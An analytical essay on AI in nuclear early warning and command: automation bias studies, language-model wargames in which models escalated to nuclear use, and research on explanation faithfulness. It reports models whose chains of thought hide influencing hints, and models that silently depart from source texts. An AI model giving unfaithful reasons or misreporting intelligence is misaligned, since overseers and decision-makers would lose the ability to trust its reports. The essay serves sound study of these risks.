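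An enemy planning an attack would most want the software to miss it. If the enemy knew that a filter discarded tracks with certain speeds and shapes, it could try to give its missiles those features. Disguising a rocket plume is hard, and fooling an infrared satellite and a radar at once is harder. Confusing the operators may be easier. Hart and Goldwater asked in 1980 whether controllers who had handled stray data well could have handled a real attack that followed it. An enemy would need only a faulty message to cause such confusion, and AI would give it more places to insert one.

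### Errors from outside the nuclear system

Systems that nobody thinks of as nuclear may be the easiest to deceive. Shanahan argues that even a well-monitored NC3 system can receive errors from conventional weapons, intelligence software and ordinary networks. AI is spreading through all of these. When several models use one another's output, a small error in one can have a disproportionate effect later in the chain, especially if people under stress trust the result. Leaders may not know that AI contributed to what they are reading, and in a crisis they may not have time to ask.

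He mentions the image-recognition models of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and language models that help staff define problems and analyse missions. An enemy could feed such systems deepfakes or tailored disinformation.

The base-rate calculation shows how an error of this kind could do harm. Suppose an image model mistakes lorries on an exercise for mobile launchers leaving their base. A language model puts the finding in a daily summary, another summary repeats it, and an analyst counts the two as separate reports. If this raises the estimated chance of attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the next false alarm from a satellite will seem 91 percent likely to be real, rather than 9 percent. No test of the warning software would reveal the problem, because every part of the warning system has worked as well as before.

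Shanahan doesn't cite a case in which an AI error reached a nuclear decision, and he accepts that some of the effects may differ little from those before AI. Human analysts also misread pictures and repeat one another. Agahi warns of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence, and gives an example from conventional war, the strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. The 1980 chip is a more modest precedent. It was part of the equipment that formatted messages, yet its failure put bomber crews in their aircraft.

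The mechanism is therefore believable, but nobody knows how often it would happen. Shanahan wants officials to map these influences, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and share the results with senior leaders. Exercises and war games would help, but he warns that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

### The case for software that looks for faults

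Supporters of AI can reply that good software should catch most of these failures. Agahi wants AI to monitor sensors for malfunctions and to reject false tracks, as Northrop's software is meant to do. If a filter removed nine out of ten false alarms and kept every real attack, the detector in the example would produce 100 false alarms for every 100 attacks, and the chance that an alert meant an attack would rise from 9 to 50 percent. Adding a second sensor that shared one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms would give the same improvement.

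If the filter also discarded one real attack in a hundred, the system would miss about 11 attacks in 1,000 instead of 1. This increase is easy to overlook because an alert would still mean about a 50 percent chance of attack.

Software that looks for faults in the equipment is safer and easier to test. It can learn from years of ordinary operation, and engineers can create faults on purpose to see whether it finds them. It might have helped in 1980. On 28 May, six days before the first alarm, displays at two command posts briefly showed 2,020 and 9,000 missiles. No one called a conference, though NORAD began a technical investigation. NORAD's staff told the senators that such false data might appear two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records until June 1980. A program that logged and compared every such glitch might have pointed to the message equipment sooner.

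A fault detector that learns what is normal from decades without an attack might report a real attack as a fault, because it would be unlike anything in the training data. The detector should therefore check the equipment and ignore how alarming the numbers are. It can test whether an outgoing message matches the incoming data, or whether two command posts that should see the same figure do. After the 1980 alarms, NORAD introduced the first of these checks using ordinary computer programs, and added a screen that showed its staff what they were sending out. Such checks also suit nuclear planners, who, according to Mishra and Reiner, have historically preferred systems with transparent and verifiable reasoning.

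The safest way for the software to handle suspected false tracks is to mark them and leave them on the screen with the raw readings. If it marks a real missile by mistake, an officer can still see the track, which would be impossible if the software had deleted it. This works only if the officer looks at the readings instead of accepting the mark.

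## How people and models behave when time is short

Having a person make the final decision protects against the software's mistakes only if that person checks for them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those statements do not ensure that the person giving the order will weigh the evidence rather than approve whatever the software recommends, which is easier with six minutes to decide.

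Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which heads of state or serving warning officers receive AI advice about a nuclear attack. The evidence comes from students, members of the public and language models, and from one war in which commanders used AI to help find targets.

### Taking advice in seven seconds

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a warning officer's job. The researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. Each cadet judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most first answers, the cadet received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly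 varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still under test.

The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from an earlier run of the same experiment, which Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). That study of 9,000 adults in nine countries found that people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much.

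Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer against a picture guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9 percent. These figures understate the risk because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after statistical adjustment for differences between the groups.

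Kahn and colleagues cautiously credit the cadets' training, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they got 77 percent of the aircraft right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and for knowledge and experience of AI. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who would follow bad advice, so lessons about AI may not explain the gap either. The public also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

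The cadets responded almost identically to the AI and the human analyst, but they changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still under test. Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration, since a well-tested system usually deserves more trust. In this experiment the adviser described as well tested didn't deserve more trust, because the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. An officer might defer in the same way to software that had passed its tests in conditions unlike those the officer faces. Petrov distrusted his console's top rating in 1983, but he knew the system well.

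People can also go wrong by ignoring good advice, a tendency called "algorithm aversion". Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is probably inflated, because only about half the advice was correct, and people would have had to reject nine correct answers out of ten to reach it. The count probably includes people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

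There is still a danger that people will reject correct output. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and shot the aircraft down. The equivalent in nuclear warning would be an officer dismissing software that had correctly spotted a faulty sensor.

Paul Lushenko's surveys of American cadets and officers are consistent with the West Point results. Kahn and colleagues summarise them as showing that some military respondents trust AI in theory but have conservative views about how people should use and oversee it. The surveys measure attitudes, and people who say they would check a machine's answer may not do so with seven seconds left. The aircraft experiment doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure either, because everyone who received advice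 had a time limit.

### What makes people check

More reliable software may make over-reliance worse. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If a filter correctly discarded false tracks every day for years, its users would have little reason to keep checking it and would be badly prepared for its first serious mistake.

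Officers may learn to doubt attack warnings, since every one so far has been false, while trusting the routine summaries and filtered displays that they see every day. If so, they would be more likely to miss an AI error in an ordinary intelligence report than in an attack warning.

Design can counter this. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, the best interfaces make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A warning centre could have officers enter their own reading before the software displays its answer. Participants in the aircraft task also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which may be one reason so few of them followed bad advice.

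An independent reading that took 30 seconds would use up a quarter of the two minutes that faster assessment might save, which seems worthwhile. Instructors could also include wrong outputs in exercises, so that officers learn what the software's failures look like before a real alarm.

Bad orders can undo good design and training. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, mistakes will follow even when no individual is biased. They interpret the dispute over Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants, in a similar way. Early reports suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

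### President for a few minutes

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation that puts the player in the president's position. In a Guardian reporter's account, reposted as ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, the simulation opens with sensors having detected 299 missiles from Russia, most likely heading for the American ICBM silos. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic, and the military aide says nothing. The player's retaliatory options would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World* from IFSH, the Hamburg institute where Kütt works. Accounts of the time limit range from seven minutes to fifteen, perhaps because the longer figure includes the briefing.

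Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Introducing an interview with Weiner in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles reports that two-thirds of participants chose to launch. Participants often escalated the conflict, even after warnings that the alarm might be false. Weiner's explanation is that people in a crisis fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and protect military assets instead of lives. In an abstract for a seminar at the program, Weiner and Kütt write that their results call into question how rationally any president would decide.

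The two-thirds share is striking but hard to interpret. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) provides transcripts of the sessions and interviews, but the researchers do not seem to have published a paper that gives the sample sizes. There is also no sign of a comparison group that had hours to decide, so it is unclear how many participants launched because they were short of time.

The options presented may affect a decision as much as the time available. Slovic (2026), in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, lists an unpublished manuscript with Weiner, Kütt and others on how the set of choices affects decisions in a nuclear crisis. If a president sees several ways to strike and no clearly labelled way to wait, striking may seem like the normal choice. Software that drafts the options could therefore influence the decision without recommending anything.

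Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* that mental shortcuts, biases and emotion distort how people see risk, and that the distortions that affect everyday choices, such as what to buy in a supermarket, may also affect leaders in a nuclear crisis. That is plausible, but a shopper has little to lose from a bad choice, so research on shopping can't show whether higher stakes make people more careful or just more frightened.

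An adversary's automation can also affect leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz gave British members of parliament and members of the public a scenario in which Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to its aid. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down. Few studies in this field include serving politicians, but these respondents were answering a survey rather than facing a real attack. The machine in the scenario also launches weapons instead of advising anyone, so the result bears on decision support only indirectly. A leader who thought a rival's response was automatic might see less point in phoning the rival's capital before deciding.

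### Language models in simulated crises

Language models have produced the most alarming results. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations in a wargame. Most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the same year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario. These studies are now mainly of historical interest. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) notes that newer models have long since replaced those in a 2024 Stanford wargame, which included early versions of ChatGPT and Claude and Meta's Llama-2 Chat.

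The best-known recent test is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and 76 percent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved some kind of concession.

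Deadlines greatly changed how one model, GPT-5.2, behaved. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four of its matches against the other models, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. The median of its highest move in each game rose from 175 on Payne's scale, a little above the level for nuclear signalling, to 900, above the level for threatening a strategic attack. Payne concludes that testers should try models both with and without deadlines, since a model that looks safe in an open-ended crisis may become aggressive when time is running out.

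But a deadline in these games was a turn number, and a side that was behind on that turn would lose. The model still had as much time to compute each move. The deadline made waiting risky, which is a different pressure from having too few minutes to think, although a president under attack would face both. Payne also acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadlines' effect from that of the rest of the scenarios, because he wrote deadlines into some scenarios and not others. The sample is also small, with four games of one kind and eight of another.

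The prompts also encouraged escalation. The instructions gave one of the two powers an unpredictable, risk-tolerant leader, and some players were told that their opportunity "may not come again". Claude repeated that phrase when explaining a decision to threaten a strategic attack. Escalation under such instructions partly reflects the role assigned to the model.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of an accident. The online critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from this count. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it called "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets", before an accident escalated the attack to full-scale war. In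 a briefing, such calm wording could make a nuclear attack easier to accept.

Panda and Reddie (2026) reply in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that wargames are meant to study human judgement, whereas games between language models produce data about language models. They are not surprised by the escalation, because the models learn from published works on strategy, which discuss threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. The models also learn from official statements, in which governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. This is a good objection to using the games to predict what a president would do. It is weaker when the model is the adviser, because a command would need to know how the model behaves before asking for its advice.

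Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran a test closer to asking for advice, in which eight models had to recommend one of a fixed set of actions in 151 short scenarios written by specialists. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers varied the country and, in some scenarios, the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. The models recommended threatening nuclear use in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

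The near-universal nuclear use in Payne's games must therefore owe a lot to his set-up. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's deadline games but hardly ever recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study. Part of the difference comes from how nuclear use was counted, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a long game but only one chance to recommend them when answering a single question. Even so, no one could have predicted either result from the other.

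Smaller changes also affected what the models recommended. Across the eight models, 31 percent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the country asking for advice was North Korea, compared with 10 percent when it was the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek's model and about four each for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM, but made no significant difference for the other five. In a study they cite, Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

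The finding with the clearest practical use is that models often answered the same question differently when asked again. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be different. The test itself caused some of this variation, because the researchers used a setting that allows randomness and shuffled the options each time. A command could ask the same question twenty times at once and show the president's advisers the spread of answers. That would expose disagreement, but agreement would not prove that the answer was right. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

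Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so nobody knows whether people would have agreed with one another more often. They also warn that their results apply only to the model versions they tested, and developers have since released newer ones. Neither they nor Payne had a person read a model's advice and then make a decision, so their work shows what advice a model might give a president's staff but not how the staff would respond to it.

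### The 2026 campaign in Iran

The closest thing to a field test is the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026. US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses image recognition to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used it before the war to do with twenty people roughly the work that took more than 2,000 in a targeting cell during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Citing a Bloomberg report, they write that in Iran the system got information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. They call such software a key part of how American forces were able to attack thousands of targets in a short period.

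The software seems to have saved time, and commanders appear to have used at least some of it to attack more targets. This fits the critics' prediction that AI would speed up conventional war. Staff in a warning centre might use the time differently because, unlike commanders in an air campaign, they don't have a long list of targets waiting. Kahn and colleagues don't report how long commanders considered each strike or how often they rejected what the system offered. Those figures would help show whether the commanders were still exercising judgement or only approving.

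Much less is known about AI's part in the strike on the school in Minab, which Agahi cites as a warning. Commanders used Maven in the campaign, but that doesn't establish that it identified the school as a target, or that officers working without it would have noticed the mistake. To settle this, investigators would need records of what the software recommended and what people checked, and no such records appear to be public. Until they are, the strike should not count as an example of automation bias.

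### From cadets to heads of state

The aircraft experiment applies best to the officers who check sensor tracks at NORAD or STRATCOM. Like the cadets in the experiment, they classify objects under a deadline. They can often check their answers, and instructors can show them their mistakes after an exercise. But cadets in their early twenties with nothing at stake are very different from an experienced watch officer who sees a possible attack on the screen. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with sergeants and with mid-career and senior officers, who might do better or worse.

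Cadets rarely followed bad advice about aircraft, but this is weak evidence of how a commander would behave when recommending a response. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always transfer to another, and the same is true of reassuring results. A cadet can check advice by comparing a wing with a picture, but a commander reading a language model's summary of an enemy's intentions has no such guide.

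Presidents are the hardest to study. They are not elected for their skill at reading warnings, and they would probably face this decision only once. *The Nuclear Biscuit* simulates their situation, and the British survey includes politicians, but neither involved advice from software. In the current procedure, a president would probably not see the software's output, only the STRATCOM commander's interpretation of it. Teaching presidents to question AI would then do little good. People who can still look at the sensor readings would have to check the output before the call.

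## What an explanation can give a decision-maker with minutes to act

The officers who check an AI system's output before the call to the president need something to check it against. Explainability is the degree to which a system can give a particular user usable reasons for a particular output, while interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how the model works internally. A model that nobody can interpret may still produce reasons that sound usable. The danger is that these reasons are unfaithful, meaning that they do not reflect what actually produced the output.

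### Who needs an explanation, and how soon

The same warning software would have to satisfy people working at very different speeds.

| User | Time available | What they need to know | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier, who decides whether the military may use the software | Months | When does it fail? | Error rates for each set of conditions; freedom to change or remove inputs; access to the model |
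| Watch officer | Seconds to about three minutes | Is this alert real? | Each sensor's own reading, and a quick way to check it |
| President | Part of one briefing | How sure are we, and why? | A sentence or two from a person who has checked |
| Investigator | Weeks or more, afterwards | What produced this output? | The saved inputs, software version and output, and a copy of what staff saw |

In Blair's timetable, satellites detect a launch at minute one and the warning team reports at minute four, which gives the watch officer three minutes. The president has even less time to hear about the software. The briefing lasts about a minute, or about 150 words at an ordinary speaking pace, and must cover the threat, the options and their consequences. Thirty words on how a model reached its score would take a fifth of that. It makes more sense for the president to ask the STRATCOM commander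 how sure the warning team is, but the commander can only answer well if the team has already had a usable explanation.

Investigators can work with much rougher material than a decision-maker with minutes to act, as long as it is complete. NORAD never managed to reproduce the 1979 failure exactly, and such an inquiry would be even harder with a language model that gives a different answer each time.

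### Readable rules, past cases and what would change the answer

The most direct explanation is the model itself, if it is simple enough to read. Suppose a scorecard gives an object two points for a bright heat source, two for a matching radar track and one for appearing over a known missile field. It subtracts three when the sun, clouds and satellite line up, and raises an alert at three points. The sunlit clouds of 1983 would have scored two plus one minus three, or zero. Oko's designers had not foreseen the problem, so they would probably have left out the line about the sun, and a score of three would have raised the same false alarm. But an officer could have seen within seconds that none of the points came from radar.

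Agahi describes comparing a new event with past launches. Software can also display the recorded events that most resemble the new one, and a display for watch officers should include past false alarms. If the closest matches are six sunlit clouds and one test missile, the officer can quickly see that the new event may be a false alarm and compare the pictures. The method works poorly for a new sensor with few records.

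A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, software that classifies objects by speed, shape and altitude might report that it would not have classified an object as a missile if its speed had been 10% lower. The officer then knows which measurement to question first. This is probably the best kind of explanation for someone in a hurry, because it identifies something outside the model that a person can check.

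### Dividing a score between two sensors

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. A common version uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among the players in a game. Here the players are two sensors and the payoff is the alert score. Suppose the model gives these scores:

- 0.10 with neither sensor
- 0.60 with infrared alone
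- 0.40 with radar alone
- 0.95 with both

Infrared adds 0.50 if it comes first (0.60 − 0.10) and 0.55 if it comes after radar (0.95 − 0.40). Radar adds 0.30 if it comes first (0.40 − 0.10) and 0.35 if it comes after infrared (0.95 − 0.60). Each sensor's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions:

infrared = (0.50 + 0.55) ÷ 2 = 0.525

radar = (0.30 + 0.35) ÷ 2 = 0.325

The two values and the starting score add up to the final score: 0.10 + 0.525 + 0.325 = 0.95.

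An officer would learn that infrared drove the score more than radar did, but not whether the infrared reading was right. The calculation uses only the model's scores, so a rocket plume and a sunlit cloud that produced the same scores would get the same 0.525. The test data of 1979 would also have produced a plausible attribution.

The averages also don't show the officer what the alert would score without one of the sensors. If the model had scored 0.30 with infrared alone and 0.10 with radar alone, with the other two scores unchanged, the Shapley values would again be 0.525 and 0.325. But an alert that lost its radar track would then fall to 0.30, instead of 0.60 as in the original example. Someone deciding whether to phone the radar station would do better with the model's four scores than with the two averages.

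The scores depend on what "without radar" means. Before about minute ten, the radars normally have no reading. Later, no reading could mean that a radar scanned and detected nothing, which is strong evidence against an attack. An attribution that treats the two cases alike would mislead the officer.

Attribution is more useful to a certifier. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note that models trained on several kinds of data often rely on whichever kind is easiest to learn from, and that their accuracy does not reveal this. If infrared accounted for nearly all of the score in thousands of test cases, a system that appeared to use two sensors would in practice be using one, and the rule of dual phenomenology would offer no protection. Calculating attribution exactly requires a score for every combination of inputs. Two sensors need only four scores, but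 a tool like Pathfinder, with 300, would need 2³⁰⁰, so engineers have to estimate the values from samples or group the sensors first.

### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model can give reasons in ordinary English, the easiest form for a hurried reader. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir says that users of its MetaConstellation platform, which combines satellite, radar and other data, can ask for clarification of its outputs. The answers may be convincing without being faithful to how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that such explanations can hide a model's failures, such as conclusions that the evidence does not support.

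Researchers often test whether a model's explanation is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and look at the cases in which the answer changes. A faithful explanation would mention the hint in those cases. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on twelve reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hint for 39.7 to 89.9 percent of the changed answers. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that Young cites, the figures were 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful reasoning in that study was longer than the faithful reasoning, so a thorough-looking explanation is no safer to rely on than a short one.

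The models acknowledged hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with people 53.9 percent of the time, less often than most other hints. A commander who mentioned suspecting an attack while asking for a summary might therefore influence the answer without the text showing it. Young also found, by searching for keywords, that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. An investigator with the full chain of thought could learn much more than an officer who saw only the answer.

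These percentages should not be applied to a warning centre, because the questions were academic, the hints were artificial and the models are no longer the latest. The measurements are also unsettled, as Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others on ordinary prompts, though still not entirely faithful. Reasoning of this quality may help a monitor spot trouble, as Baker and colleagues argue in work that Young cites, but it isn't good enough to serve as evidence that an attack is real.

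A model that summarises intelligence can also depart from the reports it is summarising. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would follow a source text that conflicted with their training. In 65.1 percent of Claude Sonnet's reasoning chains on such texts, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in its output. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without any sign of this in its reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3 percent of cases. Someone who read Claude's reasoning without knowing the original instruction could easily take it for responsible caution. In a warning centre, a model might misreport important intelligence because it conflicted with the model's training.

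Certifiers can catch some of this by changing the input and checking how the output changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) explains that reading the reasons is not enough, because a model can give a correct answer and complete reasoning that did not cause it. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes a test by Javadov and colleagues that compares a model's stated reliance on one kind of data with its behaviour after they remove that data. If a warning model's explanation attributes its score to radar data but the score stays the same without that data, the explanation is false. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models self-consistent, describes a similar test that changes the factor identified as decisive in the model's explanation.

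Inspecting a model's internals avoids relying on the model's own account. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* doubts that this is generally possible, because an advanced model stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers from which people usually cannot extract understandable rules. Researchers can still look for particular signals with a probe, a small program that tries to read one fact from a model's internal activity. Young cites work that uses probes to look for signs that an answer is wrong when the written reasoning contains none. A certifier has time for such work, but a watch officer could use a probe only as a warning, and certifiers would have to test the probe as carefully as the model.

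### Explanations and people's mistakes

Even a faithful explanation is of little use in a warning centre unless it helps people reject wrong outputs. In the most relevant recent experiment, Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge whether asking prices for used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI model that was right three times in four. Some saw only the model's combined advice, based on photographs and written specifications. Others also saw what the model concluded from each source alone, much as an officer might see separate infrared and radar assessments.

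When the separate assessments agreed, showing them made people follow correct advice more often (80.0 percent of cases instead of 70.8) but catch fewer of the AI's errors (25.0 percent instead of 37.5). When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. People took agreement as confirmation, although both assessments came from the same model and the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed.

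This result counts against the idea that displaying sensors separately will make officers more careful. But the experiment was limited. The researchers never told participants whether their answers were right or what a disagreement meant, and they drew the AI's errors from only eight wrong listings with agreement and eight without. Unlike car buyers, watch officers can train until they treat a radar that shows nothing as a reason to stop and phone. They may still be too easily reassured when both lines on the screen agree, particularly if one model processed both.

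Written explanations did somewhat better in the same experiment, raising the odds of a correct decision by about 16 percent. They did so by making people follow the AI more often, not by helping them tell good advice from bad. Even the group that saw everything made the right decision in only 66.9 percent of cases, while following the AI every time would have been right in 75 percent. Following the AI more often improves results when it is better than the person, but a watch officer is there to handle the cases in which it is worse.

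In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that written explanations of an AI's predictions didn't significantly change the accuracy of people's own predictions. The team, led from the US Army's research laboratory, asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw the prediction alone, and much of the increase with explanations seems to have come from cases in which the AI was wrong.

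The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, and a warning centre needs them to be fast. The experiment understates the delay, because the clock started only after the whole explanation had appeared on the screen. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed, a 120-word explanation takes half a minute to read. Reading four of them would use up the two minutes that faster assessment was supposed to save.

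Decision-makers may not spend their few minutes where they would help most. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants spent much less time on the AI's suggestion and explanation when the suggestion matched their first choice. An officer who already suspected an attack might hardly look at the reasons behind an alert that confirmed the suspicion.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which explanations of cause and effect helped people notice that an AI was unreliable, and reports that people are more likely to question a decision when a visual explanation conflicts with a written one. Work by Fok and Weld, cited by Mishra and colleagues, suggests that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer, which may account for the mixed results. The officers who caught the false alarms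 of 1979 and 1980 checked the sensor data. A good explanation should lead officers to that data sooner, but a well-written paragraph may keep them reading the screen instead of checking.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that checking an AI warning could cancel the time it saves, and that trying to understand the reasons for it would add further delay. If software cut assessment from four minutes to two but officers then needed three more to check its answer, the president would have

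30 − (2 + 2 + 3 + 8 + 10) = 5 minutes,

one fewer than without the software. Officers already check warnings today, however, so only the extra checking counts against the software. If a display takes them straight to the doubtful reading, they might even check faster than they do now.

### Readable models, tested models and visible evidence

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, especially when the data consist of a few meaningful measurements. The nuclear planners whom Mishra and Reiner describe have similar preferences.

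Rudin's demand is practical in the minutes available if the model is short. An officer can read a five-line scorecard at once, but could not follow five hundred rules in three minutes, even though a certifier could trace every one. The demand also suits a classifier that uses speed, shape and altitude much better than one that works from raw infrared images. No large language model is readable in this sense, so applying the demand strictly would keep them out of the briefing. For a one-minute briefing, little would be lost if ordinary software copied the numbers into a fixed template instead.

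Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued nearly the opposite about medicine, also in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and plausible theories about the body have often supported treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore prefers careful tests of whether a system works for a particular purpose to explanations of how it works. Relying on such tests takes the watch officer almost no time, because others did the testing months earlier.

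London's argument is strong for software that detects faulty equipment or recognises missiles in flight, where testers have plenty of real cases. It is much weaker for an attack warning. Doctors had millions of aspirin patients to observe, but no tester has seen a nuclear missile attack, and even the false-alarm rate takes tens of thousands of trials to establish. As Amoroso and colleagues point out, high average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular alert is one of the rare mistakes. The officer would at least need to know whether today's conditions resemble those in the tests. A general assurance that the software is well tested would not establish that and might only make the officer more deferential, as it did the West Point cadets.

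A more modest approach is to show officers where an assessment came from, how uncertain it is and whether its sources disagree, without explaining how the software reached it. Officers could read this in seconds if it were given as a single line for each sensor. The Defense Innovation Unit sought some of this when it called for a threat-analysis tool with confidence scores and records of sources. An earlier experiment by Marusich's team found that people made better decisions when shown information about an AI's uncertainty with its prediction than when shown the prediction alone.

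The confidence figure has to be calibrated, meaning that of the alerts rated 90 percent likely, nine in ten are real. Testers can check this for "90 percent likely to be a missile", because countries test missiles regularly, but nobody can check it for "90 percent likely to be a nuclear attack". If 90 of 100 objects with the missile rating turned out to be missiles, the true rate would probably lie between 83 and 94 percent. A warning screen should therefore give a figure for what the object is and leave people who know the political situation to judge whether it is part of an attack.

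Showing disagreement is harder to get right, given what happened with the used cars. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, so that nobody is persuaded by agreement. That would not work in a warning centre, where officers have to know whether the radar has confirmed an attack or has yet to report. It would be better to link each state of the display to an action. If the assessments conflicted, officers would call the radar station. If they agreed, officers would treat this as confirmation only if separate software had processed the two readings.

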